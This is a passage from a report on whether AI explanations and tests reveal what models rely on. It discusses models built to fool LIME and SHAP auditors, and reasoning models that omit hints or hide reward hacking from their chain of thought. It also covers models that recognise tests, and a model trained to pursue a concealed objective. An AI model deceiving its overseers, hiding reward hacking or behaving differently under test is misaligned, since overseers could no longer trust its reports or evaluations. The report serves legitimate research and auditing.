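To test whether explanations identify the features a network relies on, researchers need networks for which they already know those features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such networks by planting shortcuts in the training data. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the shortcut to new images switched its answer to that class more than 85%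 of the time, and as sound if every such rate was below 10%.

When a flawed network saw an image with a tag, the saliency maps highlighted the tag, but they often highlighted it for sound networks too. The researchers scored each map on how closely it resembled one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps averaged 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't, so seeing the tag highlighted would not have helped anyone tell which network they had. On the hand X-rays, the network that relied on the tag scored slightly higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.56. The methods struggled to reveal the blurred background at all.

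These figures apply only when the engineer looks at images that contain the shortcut. A map can't highlight a tag if none of the X-rays the engineer looks at has one.

The team also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's answers depend on a concept the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. But it can't reveal reliance on a concept that no one has thought to test.

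The researchers then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a network that identified dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Only one of two groups knew that the network might rely on a shortcut. Some people saw saliency maps, others TCAV scores, others the training images that had most influenced the network, and others only its answers.

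Among people without the warning, the median rating for a flawed network was 4 if they saw only its answers and 3 if they also saw any of the three kinds of explanation. The medians were the same with the warning, except that people who saw TCAV scores gave it a 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only this last group rejected the flawed network. That is a fair reading, because a 3 is the middle of the scale and a hospital would want a clearer objection. The explanations still had some effect. Without the warning, people who saw saliency maps gave a sound network a median of 4 and a flawed one a 3, while those who saw only answers gave both a 4.

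By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect shortcuts that users don't suspect, and proposes a way to compare different types of method on this task. Detection clearly depends on both the method and the shortcut, but the user of a new medical model doesn't know in advance whether its shortcut will be a visible tag or a slight blur.

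### A model built to look innocent

A developer who wants to hide something can also exploit how LIME and SHAP work. SHAP, another popular method, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the inputs. Both methods query the model on altered records that often look nothing like real ones. For example, if LIME adds random noise to a defendant's file, the copy might list 2.37 previous convictions.

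In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that recognised the altered records that LIME and SHAP use. Each model had a biased rule, such as rating all Black defendants, and only them, as high risk, and a harmless rule that used a feature unrelated to race. It also had a detector trained to tell real records from altered ones. The model applied the biased rule to real records and the harmless rule to altered ones.

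Slack and colleagues tried this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. On real cases, the models based their decisions entirely on race or, for the loans, on sex. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

A regulator could have caught these models with simpler methods. Comparing the scores of real Black and white defendants would have revealed the bias immediately. Changing only the race in a real file would probably have revealed it too, because the altered file would still look real. The experiment is evidence against relying on explanations in an audit, but it does little to weaken the case for testing behaviour.

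Explanations can also mislead when nobody is trying to deceive. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on sets of models that fitted the same data about equally well. It scored faithfulness on a scale where random explanations get about 0 and the maximum is 1. SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality. The wine data consisted of 11 correlated chemical measurements. When two measurements nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to tell which one a model is using, and the altered copies of the data that could separate them describe wines that don't exist.

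### When language models state their own reasons

Large language models can explain their answers in words, and many now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These explanations seem the easiest to use because readers don't have to interpret a map or a table of weights. But the text is itself an output of the model, so researchers have to test whether it is faithful, as they do with any other explanation.

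One way to test whether a model's explanation shows what it relies on is to add something to the question that should not affect the answer. Suppose researchers ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a hint that a professor favours a certain option. If 50 answers switch to that option, the hint probably influenced most of them. If the reasoning mentions the professor in only 15 of those cases, it has left out a cause of the answer in most of the others. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using similar hints and misleading patterns in the position of the right answers. The models' answers followed these cues, but their reasoning never mentioned them.

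In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers extended the work to models trained to reason at length. According to the summary in *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models given the correct answer as a hint often made up a derivation that led to it and did not acknowledge the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they could see no hint in a question while giving the answer the hint suggested. Karvonen and Marks found the same kind of omission in their hiring tests.

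Other tests alter the reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut a chain of thought short, rephrase it or insert a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer didn't depend on that half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence from Boppana and colleagues (2026) that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled. A reader who finds every line of such reasoning sensible may still be wrong about which lines affected the answer.

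Some results are more encouraging. An earlier study described in *Lie to Me* found that three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, though it used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. Similarly, a person who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to use the working, so a mistake in it will usually spoil the result, while someone who already knows the answer can write any working above it. Written reasoning is therefore probably more informative about a hard calculation than about a hiring decision, which a model can make without written reasoning.

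Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a programming model might tamper with the tests that its code has to pass.

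Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

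If the 26% increase fairly measures the change in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by how often the reasoning discussed hacking would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

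This policy preserves written reasoning as evidence only if the model reasons in writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps, so people can't read that part.

### Grounds for trusting an explanation

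These results raise a further problem, because people need grounds to trust an explanation before they can learn from it what a model relies on. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that this undermines the whole attempt to explain a black box with a simpler model. Their reasoning resembles Rudin's. If people knew that the simpler model was completely faithful, there would be no black box left to explain, so the explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs.

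Like the transparency regress, the second-order problem has less force against methods with known error rates, but it does show that uncertainty about a method reduces the value of its results. In the earlier example of a hospital buying a diagnostic model, a clean explanation lowered the chance of a shortcut from 30% to about 10%, assuming that 80% of sound models and 20% of shortcut models produce clean explanations. Suppose the buyers think the figure for shortcut models is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Of 1,000 models, an average of 150 of the 300 shortcut models and 560 of the 700 sound ones would then produce clean explanations, so a clean explanation would lower the chance of a shortcut only to about 21%.

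Tests like Ribeiro and colleagues' ten-word models and Adebayo and colleagues' planted shortcuts can reduce this uncertainty. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes measuring how stable and faithful explanations are for each combination of method and model. This is sensible because results from one combination don't transfer easily to another. LIME found over 90% of the important words in the ten-word models, but that is little help in predicting how it will do on a network with millions of parameters. For language models, an error rate can also go out of date. In Google's training run, the share of hacks that the reasoning left out more than tripled as training of the same model continued.

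LIME's own measure of fit doesn't solve the problem, because it checks whether the simple model matches the black box on altered copies of the input. Slack and colleagues' models applied a harmless rule to those copies, so an explanation could fit the copies almost perfectly and still miss a different rule that the model applies to every real person.

Researchers can use explanations without trusting them by treating them as suggestions to test. After saliency maps highlighted the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues swapped those markers between images. Even if the maps had been wrong nine times out of ten, the only harm would have been time wasted on false leads.

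A clean explanation is much harder to confirm than one that reveals a fault. If a map highlights a marker, an engineer can cover the marker and see whether the prediction changes, but a map that highlights only the lungs gives the engineer nothing specific to cover, leaving only the method's record of finding faults to rely on. Yet hospitals and regulators usually hope for a clean explanation when they ask for grounds to trust a model. This supports Shen's view that explanations are most useful for finding a model's limitations.

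### How far readable models avoid the problem

A model that people can read directly doesn't need a separate explanation, which could misrepresent it. If a risk score is the sum of one number for age and another for smoking, the score depends on those two numbers. Researchers can also use readable models to test explanation methods. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested LIME and SHAP against the exact importance of each input to a readable model.

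They compared ten models that used answers from 442,067 people to an American health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. The readable model was of the same general kind as the one in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern. It was almost as accurate as the best of the other nine, with an AUROC of 0.843 compared with 0.844.

But people can see exactly how a model works and still draw the wrong conclusion. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the readable model detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap, on average across training runs, from about 13 percentage points to about four. A gap remained because other inputs still carried information about sex. Someone who saw no mention of sex in the edited model might have thought it treated women and men alike. The researchers cut the gap to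 about one point by also applying a separate correction for each sex. Setting a different threshold for each sex worked equally well, including on a black box.

Readability also didn't prevent a more basic mistake. All ten models originally scored about 0.89, but their inputs included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and whether the person had had a chest scan, both of which can be consequences of the condition the models were supposed to detect. When the researchers removed these two inputs, every model's score fell by about 0.05. The readable model had accurately shown which inputs it relied on throughout, but it took medical knowledge to see that these two were no use for screening, and someone with that knowledge could have seen it from a list of the inputs.

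With images, designers can usually make only part of a model readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show people how much each patch of a picture matters. Its designers still ran Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test on its maps, and the maps changed a good deal, as they should. The test was worth running because the maps show only which parts of a picture matter. A radiologist who knows that a network relied on the upper left of a lung still doesn't know whether it responded to a shadow, the sharpness of the image or the position of the patient's collarbone.

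Large language models have no readable substitute. Their written reasoning comes closest when they can't reach the answer without it. Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning for a given task by removing steps and seeing whether the answers get worse. They can also look for the causes of an answer in the network's internal activity, but a description of that activity is also an explanation and needs its own evidence that it is faithful.

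## How explanations change people's trust

People deciding whether to act on a model's output may see an explanation, but they rarely have evidence about whether it is faithful. The psychological reading of the prerequisite claim implies that people distrust systems that come without explanations, which experiments can test. A hospital has more reason to ask whether explanations lead its doctors to follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, because an explanation could increase doctors' trust without improving these decisions.

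### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system on a questionnaire, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is how often they follow the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only if they know the right answers.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans and gets 75 right. Three radiologists, Ana, Ben and Carla, all rate their trust in it at 4 out of 5. Ana follows every answer and gets 75 scans right. Ben overrides 25 answers at random and can expect to get 62 or 63 right. Carla overrides only the 25 wrong answers and gets all 100 right. Their trust ratings don't distinguish between the three of them, and the rate of reliance, which is 75% for both Ben and Carla, doesn't distinguish Ben's random overrides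 from Carla's correct ones.

Studies that can distinguish Ben from Carla are fairly new. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of them published since 2023. Twenty of the 22 experiments studied novices, so those twenty are weak evidence about radiologists.

People's answers to questionnaires about trust can differ from their behaviour. A doctor who distrusts a model may still follow it because they have no time to check, and one who trusts it may overrule it because they feel sure of their own diagnosis. Seeing a number can also shift a person's own estimate towards it, whether or not they trust the source. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

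A hiring experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants' suitability for a job from 0 to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

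The researchers designed the charts for the wrong scores to reveal the mistake. One chart showed an applicant's grade counting heavily against them, although the CV showed that the grade was above average. People who saw the charts rated their understanding of the algorithm higher than those who didn't (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale), but their stated trust was no different. Yet their own ratings stayed closer to the wrong scores than those of people without charts, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. This result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but a questionnaire alone would have missed it. The question "How much do you trust the algorithm?" was also ambiguous, as Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge, because it could refer to the system in general or to the score on the screen.

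### Whether people trust systems without explanations

The broadest evidence on the psychological reading is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found 1,305 papers from 2017 to 2024 and kept the 90 that reported suitable statistics. They estimated an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies.

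A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rose exactly in step with explainability, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation of 0.196 gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Suppose 200 people each have a score for how explainable their system is and another for how much they trust it, and both scores follow a bell curve. Of the 100 people with the more explainable systems, about 56 would be in the top half for trust, compared with about 44 of the other 100.

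The studies' results also varied a good deal, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true correlations between explainability and trust had a standard deviation of about 0.095, which implies that most of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. The connection is therefore close to zero in some settings and moderate in others.

The average calls for caution. A correlation doesn't show whether explanations increase trust, and people who already like a system may rate its explanations generously. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, which don't usually produce a correlation. Atf and Lewis also call the effect "weak" in one place and "moderate" in another, but it is weak by the scale they use.

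If people needed explanations to trust a system, hardly anyone would trust one without them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system had got wrong, and asked them to either use each verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for certainty. The groups used the verdict 58%, 52% and 54% of the time, respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. Their stated trust didn't differ measurably either.

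This is further evidence against the psychological reading, at least for members of the public doing short online tasks. Doctors with patients to protect might be more demanding. The same study is less useful on whether questionnaires predict behaviour. It reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trusting the system and following it, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. These figures are very hard to reconcile, because the groups hardly differed in trust or reliance.

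Explanations sometimes raise stated trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people looked at explanatory charts and heat maps for seven models that did tasks such as predicting heart attacks or finding faults in circuit boards. They saw each picture once on its own and once with an explanation written by a large language model. The text raised their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

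The researchers then estimated how much of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. The text raised a person's average understanding rating by 0.351 points, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.682 extra points of trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.239, nearly all of the 0.255-point rise in trust. This fits the idea that people trust what they feel they understand, but doesn't prove it, because the experiment varied only the text. People gave both ratings at the same time, and anything that made them feel better about the model could have raised both.

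The text itself may have done so. The researchers instructed the language model to finish with how the picture helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy. The explanation for the circuit boards therefore included an earlier study's finding that heat maps had made inspectors more accurate. That finding is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works.

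Nobody checked whether the participants had understood the models correctly, or whether the models deserved the extra trust. A quarter-point gain in trust is good if people had trusted a sound model too little, but bad if the model was faulty. In the wolf and husky experiment, students rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing that it was using snow.

### Following right and wrong advice alike

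Experiments on much simpler systems had already raised doubts about the effect of explanations on decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people. Everyone got predictions from models that behaved identically, but the models varied in how many inputs they had and whether people could see how they worked. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

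This is a problem for readable models as well as for explanations of black boxes, because these participants saw the model's real mechanism. It counts less against Rudin's case for readable models, which rests largely on experts finding faults before anyone relies on the model. An engineer with a month to check a list of suspicious rules may find faults that someone with a few minutes to make a prediction would miss.

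In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations could help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than both the person and the team. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. The teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone, but explanations didn't increase that improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

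A little algebra shows why the accuracy of the AI matters so much. Suppose it is right in a share p of yes-or-no cases, and explanations make people follow it d percentage points more often, for right and wrong advice alike. People gain p × d correct answers by following more right advice and lose (1 − p) × d by following more wrong advice. The change in their accuracy is:

p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

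Suppose explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow an AI's advice on yes-or-no questions, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 2.5 points if the AI is right 75% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by 1 point if it is right 40% of the time. They are no better at telling good advice from bad in any of these cases. An experiment with an accurate AI can therefore make explanations look useful when they only made people more likely to follow the advice.

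That seems to be roughly what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 240 people saw photographs and specifications of used cars and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no measurable difference between the effect of explanations on how often people followed right advice and the effect on how often they followed wrong advice.

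Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points, which met the study's own criterion for improved reliance. But even the most accurate group, which had explanations and another aid, was right only 67% of the time. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one, so anything that discouraged overriding would have helped them. An instruction not to override would have helped more, because everyone could have reached 75% by always following the AI.

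The other aid showed what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. With it, participants followed right advice more often, by about five points, and overrode wrong advice less often, by about six. This happened only when the two assessments agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement carried no information about whether the final advice was right. Agreement probably does carry some information in most real systems, so this was a reasonable habit that didn't suit the study. When the assessments conflicted, participants acted as if they had not seen the conflict, which is harder to excuse.

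Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. A point counterfactual might be that a house's predicted price would pass a certain threshold if the house had 20 more square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 15 to 30 more. Each of the 236 participants saw one of these types, a list of how much each feature mattered, or no explanation.

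Only the interval group did measurably better than the group without explanations at estimating prices with the AI's help. When participants could later choose between their own estimate and the AI's, the interval group also chose the AI's more often. That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features. The paper interprets these results as better understanding and more trust, but the interval group was no better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house. The AI's estimates were generally more accurate than the participants', so people could have improved their own just by staying closer to the AI's. The three types of explanation didn't differ measurably from one another.

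In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested how people respond to a less accurate AI. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI whose inputs had been altered so that it was right only half the time. On average, each participant changed a right answer to a wrong one about once and a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers worse overall.

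About half the participants also saw which features had influenced the AI. The researchers used a statistical model to examine how finding the AI transparent related to these harmful changes. The direct link was negative, at −0.255, which suggests that people who found the AI transparent were more careful. But they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with more harmful changes. These indirect links added up to 0.428, making the total 0.173, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful changes.

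This is a plausible account of how explanations could both help and harm, but the researchers controlled only who saw an explanation, not how transparent, competent or responsible people thought the AI was. The comparison between people who saw an explanation and people who didn't was inconclusive. The study's figures imply that those with explanations made only about 0.3 more harmful changes each over the 12 cars, a gap that chance could easily produce.

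These studies are better evidence that explanations fail to improve judgement than that they make it worse. Mishra and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

### When explanations help

Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that whether people can check a claim predicts their reliance on an AI better than whether they have an explanation. One reason may be that people avoid the effort of checking when they can. Suppose an AI is wrong about one claim in four, and each mistake takes a fact-checker ten minutes to correct later. A check that catches every mistake saves an average of 2.5 minutes of correction time per claim. If the check takes five minutes, a sensible person will skip it and accept some errors. Checking becomes worthwhile if an explanation shortens it to one minute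 by identifying the sentence that confirms or refutes the claim.

An explanation that only sounds convincing discourages checking. If it persuades the fact-checker that the AI is wrong in only 1 of 20 claims, a check seems to save just half a minute on average, so even the one-minute check no longer looks worthwhile.

In the fact-checking experiment, all participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. About 64% opened both for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, between 10% and 28% of people followed the links. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and explanations made no measurable difference to this gap. But explanations did make people less likely to open every document. In the group without explanations,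 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence, which saves time when the summary is accurate. Warren and colleagues quote a participant who could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanation.

The earlier circuit-board study is encouraging. As Truss and colleagues describe it, a heat map showed factory inspectors where the AI predicted a defect, and their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and on faulty boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. An inspector can look at the highlighted component and see whether it is missing or crooked, but a radiologist may have no similarly quick way to check a highlighted patch of lung. A heat map also does not make it easier to check the places the AI failed to highlight.

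Experts can use explanations well too, if the explanations give them something to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI agents. For some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers and explanations of two agents, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon a wrong answer 12% more often. A player who knows the subject can compare a clue with the proposed answer in seconds.

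Even these players didn't always look for the right signs. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question predicted that an agent was correct, but players trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question. They were also more often too sceptical than too trusting. They missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a mistake with an agent's right answer, and gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of cases. Their scepticism was worst when one agent shared their mistake, in which case they rejected the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

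Across the wider literature, Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance, including methods other than explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's is one alternative to explanations. It reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

The quiz players had another advantage: they soon found out who was right. They began knowing only the agents' nicknames, such as "Magicarp", and could mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting, although they usually muted later than was ideal. On the questions that players and agents discussed, the share of wrong answers fell from 28% to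 18% over the rounds.

Participants in the car-price experiment never learned how well they had done, and a radiologist may wait years to find out which tumours a model missed. A hospital could give radiologists feedback sooner by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into their work and telling them immediately when they had accepted a wrong answer from the model or rejected a correct one.

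## Judging a model by its behaviour or by its internals

Shen thinks people should judge models by what they do, much as a hospital can test its radiologists on old scans with known diagnoses instead of studying their brains.

### Shen's levels of access

Shen describes four levels of access a person can have to a model. This report adds the examples of levels 0 and 3.

| Level | The person's access | Example |
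|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | A job applicant whose employer screens CVs with a model and hasn't said so |
| 1 | Knows about the model but can run it only in limited ways | A researcher using a company's web app that caps the number of queries |
| 2 | Can run the model at will but can't see how it works | An engineer who has trained a deep neural network |
| 3 | Can run the model at will and understands how it reaches its outputs | A judge with a copy of the three CORELS rules |

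Level 3 requires accurate answers to questions about what the model has learned, so an engineer needs more than a copy of the parameters to reach it. Engineers can use methods such as LIME to infer those answers from level 2 access, but they reach level 3 only if the answers are right.

Shen argues that level 2 access is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust a model, and that interpretability is neither. In Shen's framework, trusting a model means expecting it to keep a contract, and a computer can always check a contract by running the model. Someone who can run the model on any input can therefore check any contract without looking inside, which is why Shen considers level 2 access sufficient.

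The conclusion follows from the definitions, but only in principle. Shen accepts that checking a contract can take enormous effort in practice. The pneumonia records Caruana and colleagues used had 46 features. Even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients, and a computer that ran the model on a million of them per second would need more than two years. There are vastly more possible X-rays. Testers always have to choose a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they need more than the ability to run the model to know which ones to pick.

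Shen argues that running a model is necessary by comparing models with other software. A programmer can trust a short program after reading it, but good programmers test long ones even after reading them carefully. Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can answer certain questions about how some programs behave without running them. Similarly, doctors want trials of a new drug as well as a theory of why it should work. Although the paper's title doesn't say so, Shen applies this argument only to "many real problems", because reading can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple.

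"Necessary" still seems too strong. A long record of a model's outputs in ordinary use could justify trusting it with more of the same work, even if nobody could run it at will. A patient can also sensibly accept a regulator's verdict on a model without ever having run it. The weaker claim that someone must have good evidence of how the model behaves is easier to defend.

### What looking inside can add

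Shen concedes that interpretability has real advantages, including that it needs less data. Although people work through a simple model much more slowly than a computer runs it, a person who understands the model can think of cases that would cause trouble before anyone has collected them. Suppose a lender's rule rejects everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Someone reading the rule will quickly think of soldiers, who move often, even if the lender has never had an application from one.

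Interpretability also helps when people can't say exactly what they want from a model. Someone may see that a model is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates. Shen is wary of this, because the responsible order is to define the contract first and then build a model that meets it. That is good advice for a diagnostic model but much harder to follow for a general-purpose language model, which people use for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Such models are far more widely used now than when Shen wrote in 2022, so the concession that interpretability helps in these cases has become more important.

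Neither advantage changes the ranking of two models that people can test properly. If a black box clearly fulfils a contract better than a readable model, Shen considers the black box more trustworthy for that contract.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose testers run a model on 3,000 cases and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of that result is:

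(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the testers would have had at most about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is what it means to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The general version is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

This is impressive for a method that requires no knowledge of the model. But a model that handles a million requests a day might still fail up to 1,000 times. To lower the limit to one failure in a million requests, testers would need three million trials without a failure, and someone would have to know the right answer in each.

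The trials must also be independent, so asking the same question 3,000 times in slightly different words gives much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. And the limit applies only to cases drawn from the same source. Suppose a model fails whenever a scan comes from a certain rare scanner, which at present produces 1 scan in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 scans has about a 97% chance of including none of them. The rule of three still holds, because the failure rate is far below 0.1%. But if the hospital buys that scanner, the model will fail on every scan from it.

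An engineer who knew how the model worked might have foreseen this fault, and so might a tester who listed the scanners and tried each one. For ordinary faults like this, knowledge of a model mostly helps people choose their tests, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

### When a system can recognise a test

Unlike a scanner, some AI systems may behave differently when they can tell a test from real use. Others may pursue an aim that the tests don't cover. For example, an assistant might recommend one manufacturer's products whenever a customer asks about boilers, while its testers ask only about phones. In either case, good behaviour under test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

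An invented example shows how much weaker the evidence from testing is when models can recognise tests. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a harmful hidden aim and the rest are sound. The harmful ones act on their aim in 1 case in 1,000, and a sound model never fails. If no model can recognise a test, about 5 of the 100 harmful models will get through 3,000 trials without a failure, so a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance (5 in 905) of being harmful. If every harmful model can recognise tests and behaves well in them, all 100 pass, and the chance is still 10%. If half of them can, the chance is about 5.5%. Running ten times as many trials would hardly lower the 5.5%, because nearly all the harmful models that pass are ones that recognise tests.

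Apollo Research and OpenAI have demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for signs that they covertly work against their developers, describes this earlier work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

A defender of Shen's thesis could reply that if a model is a fixed function, as Shen assumes, it can behave differently in real use than in testing only because its inputs are different. That would be another distribution shift, which testers can remove by making the test inputs match the real ones, for example by replaying recorded customer requests. This works fairly well for a model that answers one question at a time. It is harder with an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row, because each action changes what the agent encounters next and a recording can't respond to what the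 agent does. Testers also can't replay situations that haven't happened yet.

Access to a model's internals might help in two ways. Researchers could look for signs of the aim itself, or for signs that the model has recognised a test, and discount the test result if they find any. They can also alter the model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic's researchers assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, they suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so the original test results had been a little too favourable. The researchers used the internals to improve a behavioural test without needing a full account of how the model worked.

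### Searching for a hidden aim

Testing whether investigators can uncover a model's hidden aim requires a model known to have one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at Anthropic for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and not to reveal that it was doing so.

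The finished model also exploited biases that its training data described but that it had never been trained to exploit. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim, to produce whatever reward models supposedly favour, and not just how to exploit particular biases.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it requests and read the replies.

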